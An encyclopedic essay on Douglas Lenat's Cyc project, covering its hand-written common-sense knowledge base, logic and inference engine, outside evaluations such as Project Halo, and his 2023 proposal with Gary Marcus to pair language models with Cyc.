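# Douglas Lenat on common-sense knowledge and trustworthy AI

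## Why Lenat wanted common sense written down by hand

Douglas Lenat (1950–2023) was an American computer scientist who spent almost four decades building an AI system called Cyc. Cyc holds tens of millions of statements about everyday life, nearly all of them written by hand, and uses logic to reason over them. Lenat thought that nobody should rely on an AI without such knowledge, because it would fail as soon as something unexpected happened. He explained his reasons at length in a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Douglas Lenat*, and in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), a paper he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that came out a month before he died.

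Lenat had made his name with programs meant to make discoveries. AM, his 1976 doctoral project at Stanford, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb, and arrived at the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, according to *Cyc* (2025), Yuxi Liu's long and hostile history of Lenat's later project. AM's successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules. It helped design the fleets Lenat used to win a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982, though he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit. Lenat taught at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. In 1984 he moved to Austin, Texas, as principal scientist of MCC, a research consortium of American companies, and started Cyc there. He moved the project to his own company, Cycorp, in 1995. He died in Austin on 31 August 2023. Erdem (2023), in *Douglas B. Lenat*, told colleagues of his death and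 passed on his remark that few people ever get a 2 to 10 per cent chance of changing how the world works, and that anyone who does should take it.

Common-sense knowledge is what people assume any stranger already knows, for instance that nobody can be in two places at once, or that coffee falls out of a cup when you turn it over. In Cyc, each piece of this knowledge is called an assertion. Most assertions are general rules of thumb, since a program can look up facts about individuals, such as the date of Elvis's death, in a database. Nearly all are true by default, meaning they hold unless someone has recorded an exception. Together the assertions form the knowledge base, and a program called the inference engine derives new conclusions from it. Cycorp's ontologists find pieces of common sense and write them in logic. Most of them cannot program, and many have degrees in subjects such as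 philosophy.

### The brick wall

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Lenat and his colleagues at Stanford worked on robots, programs that handled English, and expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to cases in one field. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that these systems repeatedly did impressively at first and then hit "the very same brick wall". The early success was enough for a journal article, but not for anyone who wanted a system to work on cases its makers had not anticipated. Lenat compared these programs to a dog that fetches the morning paper with no idea what a newspaper is.

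Brittleness is the usual word for a system's tendency to fail badly, often absurdly, as soon as a case falls outside what its makers prepared it for. Lenat's favourite example, which he told for some thirty years, was a medical expert system that diagnosed measles when he described his rusty car to it, because the car had reddish spots.

AM and Eurisko failed in another way, by running out of new ideas. After its early finds, AM slid back into elementary arithmetic and stopped. Eurisko eventually did the same, even though it could write new rules. As Liu tells it, Lenat concluded that people keep going because they can always borrow an idea from some unrelated part of life, as when a doctor thinks of encircling an infection like an enemy army. A program can draw only on what it contains. So Lenat wanted common sense both to keep programs from absurd mistakes and to give them enough material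 to go on learning without help. A system might manage one and not the other, so Cyc should be judged on each separately.

Lenat used a story about a rubbish truck to explain why he wanted so much general knowledge. He and his wife were driving behind the truck when its back burst and bags went everywhere. With cars all around, they had a split second to choose between braking, swerving and driving on. The bag straight ahead looked like household rubbish, which can contain anything. The bags to the left came from a fast-food restaurant, which throws away foam cartons and leftovers, so they drove over those. Lenat granted that a small set of rules may cover 99 per cent of driving, but nobody listing what drivers need to know would think to include what restaurants throw away. Since nobody can tell beforehand which piece of knowledge an unusual case will require, he argued, the system should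 have all of it.

Lenat also thought that a program could not learn common sense simply by reading. Lenat (1995) gave as examples that nobody eats while asleep, that people can normally see each other's noses but not each other's hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopaedias, even those for children, are unlikely to state such things because writers assume their readers know them. Text that does mention them can mislead. Lenat pointed out that a web search finds more mentions of water flowing uphill than downhill, because people use "uphill" as a figure of speech for the unlikely and see no need to mention that water flows downhill.

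Lenat concluded that people would have to supply the common sense. He ruled out a program that would learn it from nothing because, he argued, one learns only at the edge of what one already knows, and he was scornful of colleagues who hoped for what he called a free lunch. This seems to be the weakest part of his argument. A fact that nobody states can still leave traces in what people write, and Lenat's own ontologists came to work from such traces. They could do so because they already had common sense. The development of language models (neural networks trained to predict and produce text) would later test whether a program could do the same, given enough text.

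### A million assertions, then tens of millions

Because people would have to write common sense down by hand, it mattered how much of it there was. Early in 1984 Lenat gathered about half a dozen people at Stanford to estimate this, among them the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky and the computer scientist Alan Kay. He expected their estimates to differ widely, but they were all around a million items.

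They reached their estimates in different ways. One reasoned that a person can store perhaps one thing in long-term memory every thirty seconds, and so has about a million by the age of ten. Another multiplied the number of words a fluent speaker needs by the number of things a program would have to be told about each. A third picked a four-paragraph article from a one-volume desk encyclopaedia (Lenat thought it was about grebes), estimated how many assertions it would take to represent its contents, and multiplied by the number of articles. Minsky waited for someone to bring him an envelope so that he could do his calculation on the back of it.

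The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. One item every thirty seconds, over ten years of sixteen-hour days, comes to seven million. The versions Liu found in a 1991 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum count concepts, whereas Lenat spoke of rules in the interview. In the paper, Kay's estimate is 30,000 articles with 30 concepts each, or 900,000, and Minsky's is 200,000 waking hours up to the age of 21 with four new concepts an hour, or 800,000. A program needs many rules about a concept before it can do much with it. A million was not far off as an estimate of concepts, since Cyc had about 1.5 million terms by 2017, but it also had about 24.5 million assertions about them.

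Lenat's team took five or six years to realise that their estimate of a million assertions was too low by a factor of ten. The project had looked feasible only because of that low figure, which meant one or two person-centuries of work. Even that was too much for a professor with a handful of graduate students, as Admiral Bob Inman, the head of MCC, told Lenat when he came to recruit him; MCC could offer ten times as many people. MCC's funding grew out of American alarm at Japan's "fifth generation" computing programme, which had led Congress to let companies pool their research without fear of antitrust suits. Lenat still thought success unlikely. He expected the project to take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, according to a profile excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, and put his chances at between 10 and 20 per cent.

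### Finding the assertions and making them general

The team began by encoding encyclopaedia articles, then noticed that the articles covered what readers don't know and left out the knowledge Cyc needed. Lenat told his ontologists to ignore the black on the page and attend to the white, meaning what readers must already know to understand the text.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with the sentence "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still ..." Here "its" refers to the horse, but replacing "head" with "roof" makes it refer to the barn. Readers can tell, without help from grammar, because they know that horses have heads, that barns do not, and that barns have roofs. The ontologist wants to collect assertions like these. Examining them leads to others, such as that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse, and that the head is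 about a tenth the size of the body. All these assertions have exceptions, such as two-headed births and the mythical Cerberus, so the ontologist enters them as true by default.

Another good place to look for common sense is the gap between two sentences. Suppose a text reports that Fred Smith robbed a bank and then continues "He was sentenced". Readers infer that the police caught him, he stood trial and the court found him guilty. If the next sentence begins "The judge", they know which judge. Lenat's staff also read supermarket tabloids and asked themselves why they did not believe the headlines. One issue of the *Weekly World News* reported sightings of an ageing Elvis and, in a different article, of his ghost. The ontologist gets from this the general assertion that nothing is alive and dead at the same time.

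That last step, from Elvis to everything, kept the work finite. Lenat's standard example is that no mouse is a moose. Stating this separately for each pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2, or just under 50 million, assertions, which is more than the whole of Cyc contains. (Lenat and Marcus say a hundred million, which is 10,000 squared and counts each pair twice.) The ontologists instead connected Cyc to the Linnaean classification of species and added a single rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless a chain of links makes one a special case of the other.

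The drawback is that the rule draws its conclusions from missing links. If nobody had entered the link from mice to rodents, Cyc would conclude that no mouse is a rodent. General rules therefore depend on the classification beneath them being complete.

Ontologists must also judge how far to generalise a rule. An ontologist who has written that different horses do not share a leg can replace "horse" with "physical object" and "leg" with "physical part", and the rule still holds by default. It fails if generalised one step further, because different objects often share an owner, a price or a country of origin. Cycorp built a tool that guides the ontologist up the hierarchy, and another that identifies existing assertions which the new one seems to contradict. Lenat and Marcus estimate that generalisation reduces the work by several orders of magnitude, from a trillion person-hours to a few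 million. More staff would not have been a substitute, because when Cycorp tried larger teams, the work lost its coherence and total output generally fell.

### The knowledge pump

Lenat planned to write down only enough common sense for Cyc to start learning on its own. He compared this to priming an old-fashioned pump, which gives no water until someone pours some in. Once Cyc had enough common sense, it would be able to add to its knowledge by reading and by asking questions as a student does. When it had caught up with what people know, it would learn more by experiment. This was the second of the two jobs, the one that AM and Eurisko had too little knowledge to do.

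In the interview, Lenat described a halfway stage. When Cyc gives a wrong answer, an expert supplies the right one. Cyc then lists a handful of plausible statements, any of which would have led it to that answer, and the expert picks the one that is true. This lets someone who knows about oil wells but nothing about logic add to the knowledge base.

Lenat's forecasts for Cyc kept slipping. According to Liu, he expected in 1990 that Cyc would have enough hand-written knowledge by 1995 to start learning by itself, and in 2001 that it would have taken in all of humanity's knowledge within ten years. In 2015 he said the hand-written groundwork was 95 per cent done. In the 2021 interview he said he thought he was "right enough", meaning that the hand-written part didn't have to be complete as long as it could start the process. He said Cyc might then have to learn anywhere from the last 2 per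 cent to the last 99 per cent by itself.

Because the range is so wide, the size of the knowledge base no longer shows whether Cyc has enough knowledge to start learning. The only test is whether it does start, and it had not by 2023. Lenat and Marcus report that software had sped up the entry of knowledge but that a person still checked every assertion before it went in, and they concede that Cyc's understanding of English was often not good enough. Liu thinks Lenat had trapped himself. Cyc had to turn English into logic in order to read, but it needed common sense to do that with ordinary ambiguous English, and tens of millions of common-sense assertions had not been enough. In all of Cycorp's publications, Liu found four examples of an English sentence turned into Cyc's language, and all four were simple.

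The costs are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. By Liu's figures, an assertion cost about $5 until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. A working pump would produce a fall like that, but so would a change in what Cycorp was entering, since by then much of it was customers' business rules, which someone had already written out. Many industries achieve a sevenfold fall over thirty years with practice, and it is far less than the self-reinforcing growth Lenat had promised would bring.

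### The result, and Lenat's answer to his critics

Liu estimates that Cyc contains about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. Lenat and Marcus give the same figure for the labour, which is roughly eight minutes of work per assertion, including programmers' time. The cost is less certain. Stanford Magazine reported in 2002 that Cyc had used $60 million and 600 person-years, whereas Cycorp says on its website that $100 million went into research and development in the first decade alone.

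Liu considers the project a failure, mainly because after forty years it shows no sign of the general intelligence that Lenat had promised. Liu also objects that Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, that few people outside Cycorp used it, and that the commercial uses Liu could trace looked much like what Oracle or IBM sold without any common sense. Before Marcus became Lenat's co-author, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in a 2015 survey that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had accomplished, because nobody had published a systematic evaluation. Marcus's obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, gives him high praise for the attempt, calling him the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI (the kind that manipulates explicit statements) actually work. Wolfram (2023) takes a similar view in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture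 the World*. He thought Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it.

Lenat had heard most of this criticism by 2021, when Fridman told him that AI researchers spoke of Cyc as a beautiful dream that had never materialised. He answered that Cycorp kept a very low profile, publishing no papers and sending people to few conferences, so critics were judging it by hearsay or by something they had read ten or thirty years before. He was not much concerned about colleagues' opinions anyway, and pointed to Cycorp's customers. Hospital chains, energy companies and manufacturers by then supplied nearly all of its income, which five years earlier had come almost entirely from government.

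Cyc's low profile explains why outsiders knew so little about it, but gives them no reason to think better of it. Its customers are stronger evidence because they show that Cyc was useful, but they don't show that common sense made it useful, as Lenat claimed. In at least one case common sense plainly helped. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc picked out a possible case of insider dealing from an organisational chart, which showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Lenat also said that in a project for the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions had been there before the project began. But Liu quotes former employees, writing anonymously on a web forum, who suspected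 that much of the apparent reasoning came from solutions that programmers had built by hand for each customer. Outsiders can't check either side's evidence. Cyc probably did some of the first of the two jobs, keeping programs from absurd mistakes, but nobody has measured how much.

Cycorp has continued since its founder's death, and in September 2026 its website still described a team in Austin of computer scientists, logicians and language specialists. It is unclear what the company has done since 2023. Liu wrote to ask how large Cyc now is, who runs the company and whether it has ever tried Cyc on the standard tests for language models, but got no reply.

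## How Cyc represents knowledge and reasons with it

In 1984 Lenat's team began by writing statements that name two things and a relation between them, such as "Fred's wife is Wilma". A large set of these statements makes up a knowledge graph, the kind of network that Google and many others use to store facts. Programs can search such a network very fast. Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he gave up this format "kicking and screaming" because so much of what people say to each other does not fit into it.

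His example was a question about *Romeo and Juliet*. When Juliet drank the potion that made her seem dead, what did she think Romeo would think when he heard she had died? Anyone who remembers the play knows she expected him to realize it was a trick, because the friar was going to send him word. To represent the question, a program has to put Romeo's belief inside Juliet's and keep both separate from the fact that the message never arrived, which a three-part statement can't do.

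Much shorter sentences cause trouble too. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but Swedes all share one king and do not all share one mother. First-order logic, which philosophers worked out more than a century ago, captures the difference by the order of "there is" and "for every". The first sentence becomes "there is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king", and the second becomes "for every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother".

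Higher-order logic also allows statements about relations and about other statements. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a technical overview for customers, gives the example that one rule entered the system before another but came from a novice. Higher-order logic can also express beliefs, hopes and fears, since each connects a person to a statement. By the late 1980s the team was writing all its assertions in CycL, a higher-order language. Relations in CycL can connect more than two things. The assertion that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure upstream connects seven, and Cycorp reports using it for oil pipelines, blood vessels and road traffic.

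Cycorp claims that CycL can express anything English can, and that Cyc will draw whatever conclusions from CycL statements a person would draw from the same statements in English. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a language can express problems that no program can solve in reasonable time. Lenat said that 40 to 50 per cent of Cycorp's effort had gone into the inference engine.

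Lenat had trouble convincing other researchers that they needed such a rich language. In 2002 Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free version with only the simple part of the knowledge base, mostly statements that one kind of thing belongs to a larger kind. It had terms for night, sleep, beds and eyes, but not the rules that people sleep at night, lying down, with their eyes closed, and dislike being woken. Lenat expected researchers to notice what was missing and ask to license the other 90 per cent. Instead they told him that the free part was better than anything they had and that they would make do with it. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, complaining that people had mistaken the free part for Cyc itself.

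Lenat thought they had missed the point, but the simple part may have covered most of what they needed. They could compare the two, because from 2006 Cycorp also offered a fuller version, ResearchCyc, free for research. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) puts it at 5 million facts, against OpenCyc's 2 million. He says that most researchers used Wikipedia or WordNet, a database of word meanings, instead. But he had also heard that newcomers found Cyc hard to use, so the researchers' choice is weak evidence about whether the richer language was worth having.

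### Is the parent smiling?

Lenat and Marcus show how the inference engine works with a small case that needs only first-order logic. The task is to infer whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling.

The first task is to write the situation in logic, with p for the person, d for the daughter and e for the event. This statement, A0, records that p is a person, that d is p's daughter, that p sees e, and that e is an act of walking by d. It adds that there is no earlier event in which d walked, which is how the logic expresses "first". Six common-sense assertions are available, all true by default:

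- A1: People love their children.
- A2: People become happy on learning that someone they love has achieved something significant.
- A3: People smile when something makes them happy.
- A4: For a person, taking a first step is a significant achievement.
- A5: Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
- A6: A person's daughter is one of that person's children.

In logic, A1 reads (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)), or "for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y".

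The engine has to decide whether expressionDuring(p, e, Smiling) is true. It starts by assuming the opposite, ¬expressionDuring(p, e, Smiling), where ¬ means "not", and looks for a contradiction. At each step it takes two statements, finds values for their variables that make part of one match part of the other (logicians call this unification), and adds the result to its list. Lenat and Marcus spell out steps 1 and 2 below and say that about half a dozen more lead to the contradiction. One way to complete the chain is this:

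1. A6 and A1 together give "people love their daughters".
2. Matching this with A0 gives loves(p, d).
3. A5 and A0 give "p knows that d is walking".
4. A4 and A0 give "e is a significant achievement by d".
5. A2, applied to steps 2, 3 and 4, gives "e makes p happy".
6. A3, applied to step 5, gives expressionDuring(p, e, Smiling).
7. Step 6 contradicts the assumption that p is not smiling.

(Step 5 combines four statements, so an engine that combines two at a time needs several steps.) The engine rejects the assumption and answers yes. If the user asks why, Cyc can print the whole chain of reasoning in rather stilted English and show where each assertion came from.

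Even in this small case, the six rules omit that the daughter is a person, which A4 requires, and that her parent knows she has never walked before. A father who has been away for a month might think she had been walking for weeks. To cover that possibility, Cyc would have to represent what the father believes, which takes the kind of statement that led Lenat to use higher-order logic.

Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof. A contradiction shows only that at least one of the statements behind it is false. The engine rejects the assumption that p is not smiling because it treats everything else as certain. But the rules are true only by default, since some parents do not love their children and some happy people cry.

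A conclusion becomes less certain as the chain of reasoning behind it grows longer. Lenat and Marcus mention this danger but do not quantify it. For illustration, if each step holds or fails independently of the others, six steps that are each 95 per cent reliable will all hold with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent. For a hundred steps at 99 per cent, the probability is about 37 per cent. Cycorp writes that chains in its applications typically run to hundreds or even thousands of steps. For a thousand steps to all hold with a probability of 90 per cent, each would have to be about 99.99 per cent reliable.

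Real chains may be more reliable than this. Many steps are arithmetic or matters of definition and have no exceptions, and a conclusion may be true even if one argument for it fails. But Cycorp describes only two grades of assertion, true by default and true without exception, so a chain has no numerical measure of its reliability. The company accepts that even deduction in Cyc can go wrong for this reason, and advises that applications nearly always show several answers, with the arguments for and against each.

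### Contexts and competing arguments

A knowledge base this large is bound to contain contradictions, because people disagree, facts change over time, and things can be true in a story but false outside it. In classical logic, a single contradiction makes it possible to prove any statement. If "it is raining" is true, then so is "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese". If "it is not raining" is also true, the moon must be made of cheese. Lenat said it took his team about five years to accept that Cyc could not be consistent as a whole.

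Cyc's developers settled for local consistency. Each assertion belongs to one or more contexts, also called microtheories, and only the assertions within a context have to agree. A query for Jedi returns several names in the Star Wars context but none in the real-world context. Lenat compared this to the way people know that the earth is round but plan their day as if it were flat.

Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023. Most inherit from more general ones, so a fact entered for Texas also applies in Austin. A context can have several parents. For example, Canadian professional hockey inherits from Canadian sports, professional sports and hockey, among others. Contexts also make assertions shorter, since in the context for normal physical conditions Cyc can record that fluorine is a gas without specifying the temperature and pressure. They also let Cyc keep two experts' conflicting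 rules and report what each expert would advise.

The hard part is combining knowledge from different contexts. If P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another, Cyc must determine in which contexts it can conclude Q. It has rules for this, which are possible because CycL can make assertions about contexts just as it can about coffee cups. It is unclear how well the rules work. Davis reports other researchers' finding that the hierarchy of contexts was in places 50 levels deep, and asks whether this was deliberate or careless.

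Conflicts also arise within a context because exceptions to a default rule can have their own exceptions. For example, teachers today mostly sit at work, but gym teachers do not, although a gym teacher recovering from an injury may. Cyc therefore collects all the arguments it can find for and against each possible answer and applies further rules to decide which to prefer.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Suppose that most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak mainly Basque. One argument is that Fred speaks Spanish at home because he is a Spaniard. Another, weaker argument is that he does not speak Basque because few people in the world do. Cyc prefers the argument that he speaks Basque, because a rule about residents of Vitoria is more specific than one about Spaniards or people in general. This preference is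 sensible, but it makes the answer depend on the most specific rule being right. Most people in Vitoria actually speak Spanish at home, so entering the example's rule as fact would have made Cyc's answer worse.

When strong arguments support both a statement and its negation, and no rule ranks the arguments, Cyc accepts neither, which is a merit in a system that people are supposed to trust.

### How Cyc gains speed

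Lenat at first looked for a single language that would be both expressive and fast to reason with. Lenat and Marcus call this a trap, because a fast general method for reasoning in higher-order logic probably does not exist. Cyc instead states its knowledge in CycL and stores the same knowledge again, often several times, in forms that suit particular kinds of problem. A separate program, called a heuristic-level module, reasons with each form. Cyc had 20 such modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

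One of the most general modules handles relations that form chains. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a program could follow dozens of "located in" links one by one, starting with the link from Austin to Texas. Cyc works out all the pairs beforehand and looks up the answer in one step. This takes more storage, since a chain of 30 links produces 465 pairs, but storage is inexpensive. Other modules are much narrower. One recognises quadratic equations and applies the formula, and another balances chemical equations.

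For each question, the engine chooses the most efficient module that can make progress. That module may answer the question or reduce it to smaller ones, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer or time runs out. The engine interrupts modules that exceed their estimated time and skips those that would take too long.

Cyc also reasons about how its own search is going. According to Cycorp, it spends about 90 per cent of its time on the problem itself, 9 per cent on whether to change tactics, such as trying to disprove a statement it has failed to prove, and 1 per cent on whether to change the whole strategy. CycL can express the advice this requires. Lenat gave an example from calculus. If integrating by parts leads to a second integral that needs the same treatment, it makes sense to continue, but if it happens a third time, the approach is probably not going to work.

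New modules usually came from customers' problems. When Cyc reached the right answer too slowly, the team showed its reasoning to a human expert and asked how they had solved the problem in two seconds. Some experts said they just knew. Others described a shortcut or a special notation, which the programmers turned into a module.

When every other module failed, Cyc could in principle fall back on a general theorem prover, which worked much as in the example of the first step. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat admitted that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. He had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier. The only effect, he wrote, was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster without this "attractive but useless nuisance".

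Cyc gave up a guarantee of completeness. Given unlimited time, a prover of this type will derive any conclusion that follows from the assertions in first-order logic. (No method can do this for all of higher-order logic, so Cyc never had this guarantee for part of CycL.) Without the prover, Cyc reaches a conclusion only if some combination of its modules leads there, so it may fail to find an argument that exists.

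Users probably lost nothing, since the prover never answered in time. But Cyc now depends entirely on shortcuts that programmers thought to provide. If a question is of an unfamiliar type, none of the 1,100 modules may be able to answer it, even when the knowledge base contains every assertion needed. Cyc's reasoning is therefore brittle too, and adding more common-sense knowledge would not fix it.

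### Tests by outsiders

Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps in seconds, and that on an ordinary laptop it can answer any of trillions of trillions of common-sense questions almost instantly. These figures come from Cycorp. The best independent check is the pilot of Project Halo, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company Vulcan began in 2002. Three teams had four months to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their systems then took an unseen exam modelled on the Advanced Placement test, which American school pupils take for university credit, and had to explain their answers in English.

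Three chemists marked the papers independently. All three ranked the system from SRI International and the University of Texas first, according to UT-Austin's *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, the Texas team's own account. That system scored well enough to earn credit at some universities. Ontoprise, a German company, came a close second on correctness and Cycorp a close third. Cyc got slightly over half of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 70 per cent for the other two systems, partly because it sometimes gave more than one answer.

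Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of its rivals', but the organisers found no measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. Cyc did not lead even on the questions that called for a little common sense. It was also the slowest, taking just over twelve hours to complete the exam, while SRI's system took five hours and Ontoprise's took two. When the teams reran the exam with improved versions, SRI's system took half an hour, Ontoprise's took nine minutes and Cyc took about 27 hours.

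The markers rarely found errors in Cyc's explanations, but some ran to more than 16 pages and were so full of trivial steps that the chemistry was hard to find. So a complete record of the reasoning, which Lenat considered essential to trust, did not guarantee an understandable answer. All three systems were also poor at reflecting on their own reasoning. None could explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it, although they had the knowledge to work it out. CycL can describe reasoning, but that is evidently not enough to make a system good at reflecting on its own.

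The test was not entirely fair to Cyc. Cycorp entered a cut-down version built on OpenCyc, and SRI had four chemists helping to encode the material while Cycorp relied on its own staff. Chemistry depends less on common sense than most of life does, and Cycorp has had two decades since then to add modules and shorten its explanations. Still, Lenat argued that a broad knowledge base would help in fields nobody had prepared it for, and it did not help the one time outsiders measured this.

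Davis explained why there had been so little testing since. Unlike a translation program, Cyc has no single task to score it on. Nearly all its assertions are presumably true, since people wrote them by hand. The useful measure is therefore how much common sense it lacks, but nobody has a complete list of common sense to compare it with. An outside team would also need Cycorp's help to run any test. Davis called the number of published examples "astonishingly small", and most of those he found involved little more than sorting things into categories. He wanted to know how often Cyc has the knowledge for an inference, how often it can then draw the inference in a reasonable time, and how often it ends up with a wrong answer instead. He suspected that it was harder to keep irrelevant rules from misleading Cyc than to give it enough rules.

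Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematical software Mathematica and the question-answering site Wolfram|Alpha, objects to the whole framework. He sees logic as one formal system, good for describing certain things, and computation as the general one. A logical system can record that Mars is a planet in the solar system, but his software calculates where Mars will be. To work out how a machine behaves, he argues, Cyc would have to reason as people did in the Middle Ages, that if you push this part down, that one goes up, while his software would solve the equations.

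Cyc had already moved some way toward Wolfram's computational approach. Its modules for quadratic and chemical equations do ordinary computation, and programs like these give Cyc much of its speed. But a system still has to determine what to compute. Wolfram concedes that Wolfram|Alpha could not work out how many marbles Mary has left if she starts with seven and three fall down a drain, because it had no information about what happens to things that fall down drains. He repeatedly suggested to Lenat that they try Cyc on such problems, but they never did.

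Language models can now solve them. Wolfram thinks these models discovered logic much as Aristotle did, by finding patterns in what people say, and picked up a great deal of common sense the same way. He concludes that common sense does not require a deep logical structure, but allows that a language model may be far less efficient than a system like Cyc, and perhaps less reliable.

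## The proposal to join language models to Cyc

By 2023 ChatGPT could chat fluently about almost anything, while Cyc still had trouble with ordinary English. In his last paper, Lenat proposed joining the two kinds of system so that each would make up for the other's weaknesses. He and Marcus had spent about a year on a manuscript of nearly 40,000 words about what had worked in Cyc, what had failed and what Lenat wished he had done differently. When Lenat realised how little time he had left, he wrote this shorter paper instead. Marcus helped him polish it and called himself the junior partner.

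### Plausible but not correct

The paper's main criticism is that companies train language models to produce plausible text, which is not always correct. The difference often doesn't matter, because the patterns in what people write largely reflect the world, but it does when a false answer looks just like a true one. A doctor who got an unexpected answer from ChatGPT asked for a reference and received one to an article in the *European Journal of Internal Medicine*. The journal was real, and the named authors had published in it, but the article did not exist. Lawyers also got into trouble when they cited six court cases that ChatGPT had made up.

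Other mistakes were ones that no person would make. ChatGPT correctly said that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, but when Lenat and Marcus asked whether he dies during the play, it answered that there was no way to know. It also got wrong whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, and whether a skateboard would work as well if its wheels weren't round. A web search doesn't answer the question about cats, and finds few mentions of water flowing downhill, because people rarely write down what everyone already knows.

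Lenat and Marcus attribute these failures to the models' limited understanding of everyday life. Their evidence is a few mistakes. They don't report how often ChatGPT answered such questions correctly, or how Cyc did on the same ones.

### Sixteen requirements

The paper lists sixteen capabilities that a general AI should have before people trust it where mistakes are costly. They fall roughly into five groups:

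- Reasoning: deduction, induction (generalising from cases), analogy, abduction (inferring the likeliest explanation), and weighing arguments for and against.
- Handling complicated statements: "every" and "some", as in "Every Swede has a king"; beliefs, hopes and fears; and things that are true only in some contexts.
- Awareness of itself and others: explaining its answers, revising them when new information arrives, knowing the limits of its own knowledge, and judging what the other person knows and wants.
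- Practical fitness: enough speed, enough command of language and the physical world for the job, and broad and deep knowledge.
- Ethics: explicit principles that the people affected can inspect.

The paper's list begins with explanation. If a user keeps asking why, the system's answers should become more basic until they reach first principles or facts that it takes as given. The system should also have a record of where every fact and rule it used came from, and its explanations should leave out whatever the user already knows. Lenat and Marcus admit that people rarely hold one another to this standard, but they think it is necessary in science and in decisions about a family's health or money.

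Lenat had a personal reason for wanting AI systems to explain their conclusions, which he described on the Lex Fridman Podcast. In about 1981, doctors diagnosed meningitis in his baby daughter, Nicole, and wanted to do things that frightened her parents. The doctors would not explain why they believed it was meningitis or what the alternatives were. Ted Shortliffe, a physician and colleague of Lenat's at Stanford, had been building MYCIN, a program that applied medical rules to diagnose such infections. They got Nicole's chart and entered her case. MYCIN produced the same diagnosis and recommended the same treatment, but it could also show the reasons for both, step by step. Lenat said this "made all the difference in the world", because he and his wife no longer had to trust the doctors blindly. He contrasted MYCIN with a machine-learning system that recommends an operation, gives "0.83"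 as its reason and, if the patient wants more detail, gives "0.831".

The story supports only half of Lenat's position. MYCIN was an expert system, the kind of program he considered brittle. It had no common sense, and its explanations came from a modest set of explicit medical rules. So a system can explain its conclusions well without tens of millions of assertions about everyday life, at least in cases its makers prepared it for.

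### Five ways to combine the systems

In four of the five combinations that Lenat and Marcus propose, Cyc helps the language model. The simplest is for Cyc to check what the model claims. Each system could also look for arguments against the other's output. Users might be suspicious of a claim from the model that no logical argument supports, or of a conclusion from Cyc that resembles nothing anyone has written. Such checks could well have caught the mistake about Romeo, since a man who kills himself at the end of a play has died during it. They would not have caught the invented article, because common sense doesn't rule out another paper by real doctors in a real journal, and the only way to find out whether it exists is to look it up.

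Cyc could also supply training material for future models by reasoning forward from its assertions to generate millions or billions of common-sense statements. If its handling of English improved, it could remove falsehoods from the training text, or repair them by adding the missing context. But the generated statements would only be true by default, and each would be subject to the exceptions to every rule used to derive it. Cycorp's staff had checked every assertion by hand, which nobody could do for a billion conclusions.

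During a conversation, Cyc could take the last few things said, derive consequences the model had missed, and pass them back for the model to put into good English. Lenat and Marcus compare this to the extension that let ChatGPT use Wolfram|Alpha.

Finally, Cyc could explain the model's answers by giving an argument for each, with the source of every step. That would help a doctor decide whether to accept an answer. But the argument would not show how the model reached the answer, which matters because a model that reaches a right answer for a bad reason may be wrong the next time.

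### Turning English into CycL

The remaining combination, in which the model helps Cyc, matters most because the others depend on translating between English and CycL. Lenat and Marcus describe a trial with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 had to write a CycL question asking whether the listener had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022.

The result amazed the Cyc team at first glance. GPT-3 had nested the conditions sensibly, split the date into day, month and year, and replaced "the capital of France" with Paris. But the last line, (touched ?object ?date), meant that the date touched the object. Nothing in the translation stood for "you", and several relations had the wrong name or the wrong number and type of arguments.

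Lenat and Marcus thought Cyc might work more easily from the original English sentence and a CycL translation, even a garbled one, than from the English alone. Cyc would repair the translation and then check whether it could already prove or disprove the statement. They also suggested training the language model to translate by using Cyc's own assertions, which Cyc could already turn into passable English with templates. The model would translate those sentences back into CycL, and Cyc would correct the result against the original assertion. This would provide tens of millions of exercises with known answers with little effort.

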